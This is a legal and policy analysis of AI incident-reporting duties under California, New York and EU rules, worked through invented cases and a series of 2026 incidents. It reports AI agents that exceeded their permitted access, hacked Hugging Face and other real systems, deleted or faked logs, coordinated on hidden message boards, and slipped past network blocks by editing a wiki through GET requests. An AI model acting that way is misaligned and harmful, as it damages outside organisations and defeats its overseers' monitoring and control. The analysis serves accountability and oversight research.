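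Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The signatory must report the incident if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", even without proof.

In an invented example, a factory uses an AI agent to run machinery. On 1 June the agent ignores a command to stop and a worker dies. On 4 June the developer reads about the death and asks the factory for its logs. On 6 June the logs show that the agent probably ignored the command. On 16 June the developer's incident committee formally concludes that the death was a critical safety incident.

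New York would expect a report by 9 June, counting from the logs, though a company might claim it had until 19 June by counting from its formal decision. In the EU, a signatory would have until 16 June. California's deadline would be 21 June if discovery means reading the logs, and 1 July if it means the committee's decision. The deadline for first notifying a regulator of the same death, on the same evidence, could therefore vary by just over three weeks.

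In both states, a developer that learns that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule would probably apply if other factories ran the same agent and it might ignore the next stop command. In California, the developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Cal OES may not be the first to learn of the incident, because the emergency notice can go to a different authority.

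The emergency rule has a large gap because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that its model had broken into the controls of a dam, but nobody had yet been harmed, the break-in would not qualify unless the model had also deceived the developer in the required way. SB 53 would then not require the developer to warn anyone within 24 hours, though other laws might, and most companies would presumably call the authorities anyway.

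### What a report must contain

A report to California or New York must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The factory developer could meet both states' requirements in three sentences. Neither law requires it to name the model version, explain the cause, identify the victims or describe a remedy. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The regulators could ask for more, since these four items are the minimum that each reporting system must include.

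Samwald and colleagues require much more of a signatory. Its initial report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and the people it affected
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's part in it
- the signatory's response
- any action the signatory recommends to the authorities

The signatory must record what it doesn't yet know. While the incident remains unresolved, it sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report. This adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The root-cause analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed. Signatories agree that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

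The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The template's fields follow the Code's list, and a company that hasn't signed the Code could use the template to show that it has met its duty under Article 55.

In both states, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's own frontier models, which leaves some doubt about whether it includes modified copies. Industry groups asked California's legislators to state that a developer is not responsible for a model that unaffiliated companies have substantially changed, but the law has no such clause. A developer that releases its weights openly may therefore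 have to decide whether it must report an accident involving someone else's altered version.

Federal reports could eventually replace the state ones. Cal OES and the New York office may each designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chose to follow it would satisfy the state's rule by reporting federally. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time, but California would not, so Cal OES might not learn of an incident that a federal agency knew about.

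### Summaries of risks from internal use

SB 53 also requires reports that don't depend on an incident. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Unlike New York, California doesn't require the regulator to agree to that schedule.

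According to the committee's analysis, the duty exists because the most serious risks may appear well before release, when no transparency report is due. Legislators had earlier planned to make the internal assessments public, but chose to have confidential summaries sent to the state instead.

The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to summarise. It couldn't easily stop assessing these risks altogether, because it must follow its own framework, which has to cover them. But it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain or require a list of occasions when a model evaded monitoring.

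The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called the quarterly schedule unnecessary. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. Legislators kept the schedule but required Cal OES to limit access to staff who need the information.

### Three invented events

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers, and the developer finds out the next day but nobody has been injured, California and New York don't require a report. This is true however capable the model is and whoever has it. To report the theft voluntarily to Cal OES, the developer would have to explain on the form why it was a critical safety incident, even though it wasn't one. The developer also couldn't be sure that the confidentiality rule for critical safety incident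 reports would protect what it sent.

Under the EU Code, the theft looks reportable within five days, because Samwald and colleagues list the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. But their glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act does not include a breach among the outcomes that make an incident serious. A signatory could therefore argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property, and that signatories are supposed to interpret the Code's terms in light of its purpose. The AI Office's argument is stronger, because the five-day deadline would otherwise cover very few thefts, and a cautious signatory would report.

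**A model that hides its actions.** A developer's staff use an unreleased model to write software. During an ordinary task, the model finds a password, uses it to open a database it has no permission to use, and deletes the log entries that recorded this. The staff restore the logs and find that the model read some test results and changed nothing else.

The incident easily meets most of the conditions for deception, because the model deceived its developer outside any evaluation and defeated the monitoring by deleting the entries. The company would argue that reading test results does not increase the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A regulator could answer that the law's definition includes evading the developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and that a model that deletes logs over a small matter might do so over a large one. If the company accepted that argument, it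 would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If it didn't, Cal OES might learn of the behaviour from an internal-use summary, or not at all.

This wouldn't count as a serious incident under the EU Code, since the model caused no serious harm. A signatory might have to treat it as a near miss, which Samwald and colleagues define as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses individually. But if a near miss suggested that the model's risks were no longer acceptable, the company would have to reassess its Framework and send the AI Office any updated version.

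In the factory accident above, the agent ignored a stop command, which is a plausible loss of control, so the developer would have to report the accident in California, New York and the EU. If the agent had instead obeyed every command but misread a sensor and told the worker that a machine was off, with the same fatal result, the developer would probably have no duty to report in California or New York. It would still have to report under the Code within ten days.

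| Event | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Signatory of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, no injury | No report | No report | Probably within 5 days, though the AI Act's definition leaves room for dispute |
| Model deletes logs during internal work | Within 15 days if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours on the same condition | No incident report; possible reassessment of the Framework |
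| Fatal accident, model ignored a stop command | Within 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | Within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | Within 10 days |
| Fatal accident, model made a mistake | Probably no report | Probably no report | Within 10 days |

### Is the threshold too high?

Legislators in both states considered broader rules. Under the RAISE Act as New York first passed it, reportable incidents could have included breaches by outsiders or alarming behaviour by a model, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law, and legislators negotiated some stricter terms back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. The final law kept the original bill's 72-hour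 deadline but not its wider range of incidents. California's final law was broader in one respect, because it lowered the catastrophic-risk threshold to 50 deaths from the more than 100 given in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Critics of the high threshold can cite the California Legislature's own finding that timely reporting would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the state respond when dangerous capabilities appear. A rule that requires reports only after an injury serves these aims badly. Recorded misbehaviour includes models entering outside databases without permission and trying to switch off their monitoring, which would usually injure nobody. If developers report almost none of it, the state's annual incident count could be close to zero in a year when models misbehaved often, and officials might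 mistake the low count for a sign of safety.

The harm requirement also means that the duty tends to cover events that are hard to hide. A death usually leads to an investigation and often to a lawsuit. The developer's report can still add something important, since investigators may not know that a model was involved. But only the developer is likely to know about an agent that altered logs inside the company. The state relies on the deception category for that kind of event, and there the company makes the first and often the only judgement.

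Supporters of a narrow rule worry that a broad one would produce too many reports. If a developer's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and misreported what they did in one task in a million, a rule covering every deception would require that developer to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. Cal OES must review every report developers submit, so its staff could easily overlook a serious one among thousands of trivial ones.

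Each report also takes up engineers' time while they are still investigating. The three industry groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could penalise them, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Legislators didn't grant the correction period. Missing facts are a weak objection to a four-item report that the company can amend, but a stronger one to the EU's more detailed report, although signatories may leave gaps in it if they record them.

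A narrow rule may also give companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents. If every concealed action were reportable, a company that read its agents' logs closely would have more to report than one that didn't, and each new monitoring tool would bring more legal work and more chances to miss a deadline. This is a good argument for the exception for deliberate tests and a reasonable one for keeping minor lapses out of the 72-hour rule. It is a weaker argument for the harm requirement. A company that doesn't look for stolen weights can lose its most valuable asset, so it has strong reasons to look whatever the law requires.

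The arguments about volume and cost apply mainly to urgent, individual reports. A signatory to the EU Code can combine similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the same reporting period, and can submit data on near misses with its final report on a serious incident. Large developers already send California summaries every few months, and including a count of concealed actions during internal work would add little to their cost. Objections to requiring this count would have to rest on secrecy, or on the fear that developers would look less carefully for concealed actions if they had to count them.

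## Did the laws require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and who reported it first?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the state agency that receives such reports said no report was required. EU law probably did require one. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the intrusion, and OpenAI was the first to say that its models had carried it out.

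### From the first warnings to the full accounts

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that stop its released products from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside a sandbox, a closed test environment with no open route to the internet.

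The trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. An agent in a training run needed online files for a spreadsheet task, could not reach them, and tried unsuccessfully to break through an internal service that supplies software packages. A few days later, agents began leaving notes for each other in that service, and the notes grew into a shared message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. At about the same time, an internal team noticed both an agent using the board and agents going online without permission.

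On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service, so they took it offline and blocked the weak points they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The next day agents were back on the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on its live systems, take credentials and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents had opened was five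 datasets that seemed connected to hacking benchmarks.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July. It described an autonomous AI agent but did not name a developer. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity in its research systems, which it did not yet connect with the Hugging Face breach.

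OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

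More detail came out over the next five weeks. OpenAI added updates on 28 and 29 July, Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem, and OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent study of the agents' behaviour the same day.

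### Who was first, and with what

Hugging Face was the first to report the attack publicly, three days after the agents' activity in its systems ended. Five days later, OpenAI was the first to publicly identify the developer whose models were responsible. Both dates matter because Hugging Face had already described the attack before OpenAI's statement, but until that statement other companies did not know where the attack had come from.

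OpenAI spoke up quickly once it had made the link, but Hugging Face helped make it by confirming that the credentials matched. Hugging Face already had an OpenAI server name in its evidence, so it might well have identified the source itself.

Hugging Face saw only the end of the earlier misbehaviour inside OpenAI, and no other outsider was in a position to report the message board. OpenAI's staff had noticed the board by late May, but the company first disclosed it in the Black Hat talk, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. The public therefore heard about it roughly ten weeks after the company did.

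The date of the first notice to a regulator is not public. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a local news report from late July. European Commission officials said OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public, which would mean before the statement of 21 July.

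### The state definition, applied step by step

Days after OpenAI's first statement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the states' definition of a critical safety incident to the attack. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the three categories that require actual harm did not apply. The remaining category was deception against the developer.

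Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because they had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents could also have been using every means they had to solve the task, and no public information in July showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The August reports made deception easier to establish. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR had found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI disclosed that one group of agents had planted its own software in the test system under the name of a trusted component, in an attempt to get a test target to run it. OpenAI found no sign that any system did. Faking a log clearly misleads the people who rely on it, and it meets the requirement that the deception target controls or monitoring. Exploiting a software flaw to reach the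 internet subverts a control but isn't obviously deceptive.

Commentators disagree about whether SB 53's exception for evaluations applies. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argued that it excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking in a controlled environment. Their reading fits the text better. OpenAI could reply that the test prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" (OpenAI, 2026), and that a model encouraged to defeat security can be expected to defeat the tester's as well. Even if a court accepted that argument, it wouldn't cover the events of May, when the first agent to attack the package service was trying to complete a spreadsheet.

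Arnold and Llerena expected the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability increases the possible consequences of anything an agent does, but so do most improvements in AI models. They thought an attack that injured nobody and cost comparatively little fell far short of the mass harm the law addresses.

A regulator could cite OpenAI's own words against it. In August the company called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. If an event short of mass harm can demonstrate a materially higher risk, this one is a strong candidate, because hundreds of agents cooperated against a company nobody had told them to attack,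 and some of them falsified logs. OpenAI could answer that its statement was about cybersecurity in general and that the agents were trying to get test answers, not to cause casualties. The legal text does not clearly favour either side.

The timing adds to the uncertainty. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day reporting deadline was 4 August. The public evidence about faked logs appeared 22 days after the deadline. OpenAI may have known more privately, but it was still investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must settle questions about deception and risk before the law requires a report, even though the report is meant to help answer them.

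### No report to California on the public record

There is no public record of a report to Cal OES about the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He did not have the August reports, which came out 16 days later. Cal OES has since defended the narrow threshold, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

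The lack of a public record proves little, since OpenAI could have voluntarily sent a confidential report. But Snow's answer makes it unlikely that Cal OES had received a report it considered mandatory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI seems to read the law as Cal OES does. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It would have had less reason to ask if it believed the law already covered the attack. The request isn't neutral evidence, though, because a company that did not report has an interest in saying it had no duty to.

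Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it would have given the state several ways to act. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in vindicating the bill. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and unfair competition.

### Why the EU rules reach further

For Europe, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They argue that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

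The AI Act and the state laws differ mainly in which harms they count. The Act's list of serious incidents includes serious harm to property, with no minimum sum. Hugging Face lost control of part of its production infrastructure, along with credentials and private code, and had to investigate and repair the damage. This is plausibly serious harm to property under the Act, but it falls far short of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. An official applying the Act doesn't have to decide whether an agent deceived anyone, what a test was meant to elicit, or whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased.

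The EU rule depends on the outcome, so a small change in the facts could mean that an incident doesn't have to be reported. If OpenAI had stopped its agents after they reached the internet but before they entered another company's systems, the escape would have been just as alarming a sign of what the models could do, but it would probably have been a near miss that nobody had to report individually. The takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July damaged its own systems. To treat that damage as reportable, the AI Office would have to argue that harm to a developer's own property counts and that the harm was serious.

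Whether the reporting duty applies could also depend on which model misbehaves. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face intrusion to a research prototype that it never intended to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, had executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied part of a private dataset into a public one, so OpenAI would have struggled to rely on the exclusion. Another developer whose unreleased prototype acted alone might argue that the duty did not apply, although the Act's recital on incidents during development supports the opposite reading.

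The word "serious" is also open to dispute. DLA Piper notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this. Hugging Face reported no effect on customer-facing models, datasets or packages beyond the five datasets. A company with a similar but smaller breach could cite such facts and conclude that the harm to property was not serious.

OpenAI had a duty to the EU in July, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's public statement.

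### What a report would have contained

If California had required a report, OpenAI could have met the minimum with a short paragraph that gave the date as 11 July, stated that agents under evaluation had evaded its monitoring and entered another company's systems, explained why this raised catastrophic risk, and noted that the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's first public statement went well beyond this minimum.

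| Subject | Minimum report under state law | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | OpenAI's report of 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A short and plain statement | Agents left a test and entered Hugging Face to get the answers | A dated sequence from May to late July |
| Earlier warnings | Not required | None mentioned | Incidents in May, June and early July, including the decision to let a test continue |
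| Models | Only whether internal use was involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model | Separate accounts of what each model did; the research model drove most of the attack |
| Other companies | Not required | None named as affected; four accounts on four services added on 28 July | The use of an account at an unnamed organisation and of an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company |
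| Response | Not required | Tighter controls, in general terms | Dated containment steps and a plan for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response |

Arnold and Llerena had listed the questions that OpenAI's first account left open, including how hard the escape had been, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly it told the affected companies. The August report answered much of this. The response started with an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems, eight days after the break-in began. Similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials.

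OpenAI's first statement, in July, described its test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both claims had some basis, since the environment had real restrictions and an internal alert did begin the investigation. But readers could not have known until the August report that agents had been getting round the isolation since May, or that Hugging Face's evidence had helped OpenAI identify itself as the source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the August report as showing that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several warnings.

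The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, mainly added detail on how the agents worked together. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. Fortune says their review covered 7 to 13 July, which leaves out every warning before the attack. Mission Local says it covered 26 June to 13 July, which still leaves out May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

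The account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. It is more credible because it includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test go on. But OpenAI wrote it while legislators were asking questions, and the independent study was not allowed to test it.

### What the case shows about the law

So far as the record shows, SB 53 did not produce any of these public accounts. OpenAI might still have disclosed the attack if Hugging Face had said nothing. KQED reported that OpenAI had disclosed a separate sandbox escape on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the attack. The company evidently saw some value in publishing such events.

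The case also does not show that voluntary disclosure works well enough. Hugging Face had already gone public and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. Once OpenAI had made the link, staying silent would have carried a high risk that Hugging Face would expose it, leaving OpenAI with far more to explain. Almost any developer in that position would probably have published something, with or without a law. The quality of what OpenAI published does reflect its own choices, since it could have stopped at the statement of 21 July.

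The internal events of May and June are a better test, because only OpenAI could report them. It told the maker of the package service about a security flaw on 6 July, as is normal in the software industry. It did not tell the public that its agents had found and exploited that flaw until August, when the Hugging Face attack had made the subject unavoidable. OpenAI may have mentioned such behaviour in the confidential summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires, but nobody outside the company and the state can check.

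Publication also led Anthropic to check its own models. At the 10 August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs because of the attack and had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If OpenAI had reported the attack only to Cal OES, in confidence, Anthropic would not have had this reason to look.

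A clearer duty to report the break-in would not have changed who reported it first. Counting from 20 July, California's deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline, had its law been in force, on 23 July, both after OpenAI's public statement. A duty to report the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own systems could have made a difference. OpenAI found that takeover on 5 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Even then, an official might not have understood the report or acted on it in time, since the OpenAI leaders responsible for security incidents had not yet grasped the importance of the message board.

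## Who reported the other AI incidents of 2026 first?

Developers were the first to tell the public about three of the nine AI incidents in the table below. Victims were first twice, government bodies twice, outside researchers once and a newspaper once. When OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had published or kept quiet, they pointed to their own practices and to earlier disclosures. Neither said a law had required it to publish.

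A first public report counts here even if it did not identify the model responsible. A dash marks a point the table leaves open.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First public report | Delay | Legal duty cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim: Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days | None by OpenAI, which cited its usual security procedure |
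| Failures of a long-running OpenAI model in internal use | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | Developer: OpenAI, 20 July | — | — |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Developer: Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest; 6 days after discovery | None |
| Meta's incident | — | — | Developer: Meta, 5 August | — | — |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki | 24 May–2 July | Probably 21 June | Outside researchers, 4 September | 103 days; 75 after OpenAI probably knew | None by OpenAI, which said no clear standard existed |
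| Google's incident | — | — | Press: *Wall Street Journal*; Google confirmed it in September | — | — |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Government: Australia, 24 September | 98 days; at least 43 after OpenAI knew | None; Australia sought advice on possible offences |
| OpenAI agents burden Wikimedia's sites | — | — | Victim: Wikimedia Foundation, 5 October | — | — |
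| Incidents in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests | — | — | Government: the institute | — | — |

Fortune (2026) dates the agents' first entry into Hugging Face to 9 July, which would make that delay seven days.

The rows for Meta, Google and the UK institute show who spoke first but do not help compare delays. Meta's statement came six days after Anthropic's. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) names Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers whose agents had been involved in breaches since May, but gives no details. Google confirmed its incident only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it was reporting on its own tests, much like a developer reporting on its own evaluations. Without these three rows, developers were first in two cases out of six, the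 same proportion as with them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stressed that this was not a successful hack and concluded that OpenAI had apparently learned from outsiders what its own software was doing. Wikimedia had good reason to look because it was paying for the servers.

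### OpenAI's post on a long-running model

The clearest case of a developer volunteering bad news is OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. It concerned a model trained to work on one task for a long time, which a limited group inside the company was using. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control. KQED described the episode as a sandbox escape.

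No outsider seems to have been about to reveal this, but OpenAI published it after making its fixes and presented it as a general lesson about safety, which does a company little harm. The timing also limits what the post can show about OpenAI's candour under pressure, since 20 July was the day its investigators connected its agents to Hugging Face.

In September, OpenAI had to explain why it had not disclosed the takeover of a German website. It said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already shared, and linked to earlier publications, apparently including this post.

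### Anthropic's three break-ins

Anthropic began the review of its test logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the three break-ins to six of the 141,006 runs the company searched. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models.

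The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company whose web address matched the target's name, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's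 scanner, whose credentials the model then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real.

The victims were in no position to report the break-ins first. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the activity. Only Anthropic and Irregular were likely to connect the break-ins with an AI model. The earliest break-in happened in April, so the evidence had been in test records for about three months.

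Anthropic found signs of the problem on the first day of its review and identified all three incidents on the second. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic called the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained. But without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins could have stayed unknown to the victims, the public and Anthropic's own management.

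No one was hurt, and by Anthropic's account the models neither tried to escape their test environment nor deceived the company, so California's law probably did not require a report. Under the EU rules, the question is the same as for Hugging Face: whether stolen credentials and data count as serious harm to property. If they do, the five-day deadline in the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, would have expired on 29 July. Anthropic's post doesn't mention a regulator.

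Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend). It had some basis for this, since it had given Claude false information about its surroundings. But it also said that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed, because it had gone to such lengths to publish the package. Anthropic disclosed the incidents, although a developer that disclosed only alignment failures could have used the first judgement to justify publishing nothing.

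### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that visitors can edit, like Wikipedia. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used it to publicly leave each other answers, links and advice while doing timed research tasks. OpenAI had meant them to read the web without writing to it.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explained how the agents got round OpenAI's restrictions. Web browsers normally use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit changes. OpenAI's system blocked POST requests to all but a few approved addresses, but the old software behind DseWiki also accepts edits through GET, so an agent could change a page while appearing only to fetch one.

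Willison's timeline begins on 11 May with test edits on a practice page of UseModWiki, the site of a similar program. Agents started posting on DseWiki itself on 24 May. A moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. In the week after 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. They worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. According to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, one agent posted a way round a network restriction on 20 June, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it worked.

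Activity fell to zero on 22 June. The researchers who later investigated found that addresses belonging to OpenAI had visited the site the day before, tbreak reported. One more burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the discovery on 4 September. They attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. Press reports of more than 15,000 edits refer to the same site, while the figure of about 18,000 posts covers several public wikis. Reuters published its own report on 4 September, drawing on the research and on people inside OpenAI. The table credits the researchers because they found the evidence, though the press could claim to be joint first.

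After the Hugging Face attack, they set out to find other AI agents on the internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software accept edits through GET requests. Its answer included early wikis, which they then probed with a script. Anyone could have done the same in May, but would first have had to suspect there was something to find.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents were responsible, but several clues had already pointed to the company. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to it, such as OpenAIResearcher, though anyone could have chosen those names. Centrum.cz reported that 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The visits on 21 June were stronger evidence, because activity stopped within a day of them.

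It is less clear when OpenAI knew. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nobody had noticed the activity until late August and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged none of it. That is hard to reconcile with the moderator's clean-up on 2 June or the visits from OpenAI's addresses. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks" before September and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. The accounts could be consistent if engineers stopped the agents in June and senior staff understood the scale only later. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

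OpenAI explained how it had classified the event in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced in full. The company said that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and had written about it in system cards. It had handled Hugging Face as a security incident because other parties were harmed, but it put the wiki in the research category. The wiki incident also harmed another party, a small site whose moderator spent part of June deleting the agents' pages.

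Four anonymous sources told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison called this denial narrow, and it doesn't address the decision not to publish. No one has published documents that would settle the dispute.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Companies are not legally required to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a subpoena.

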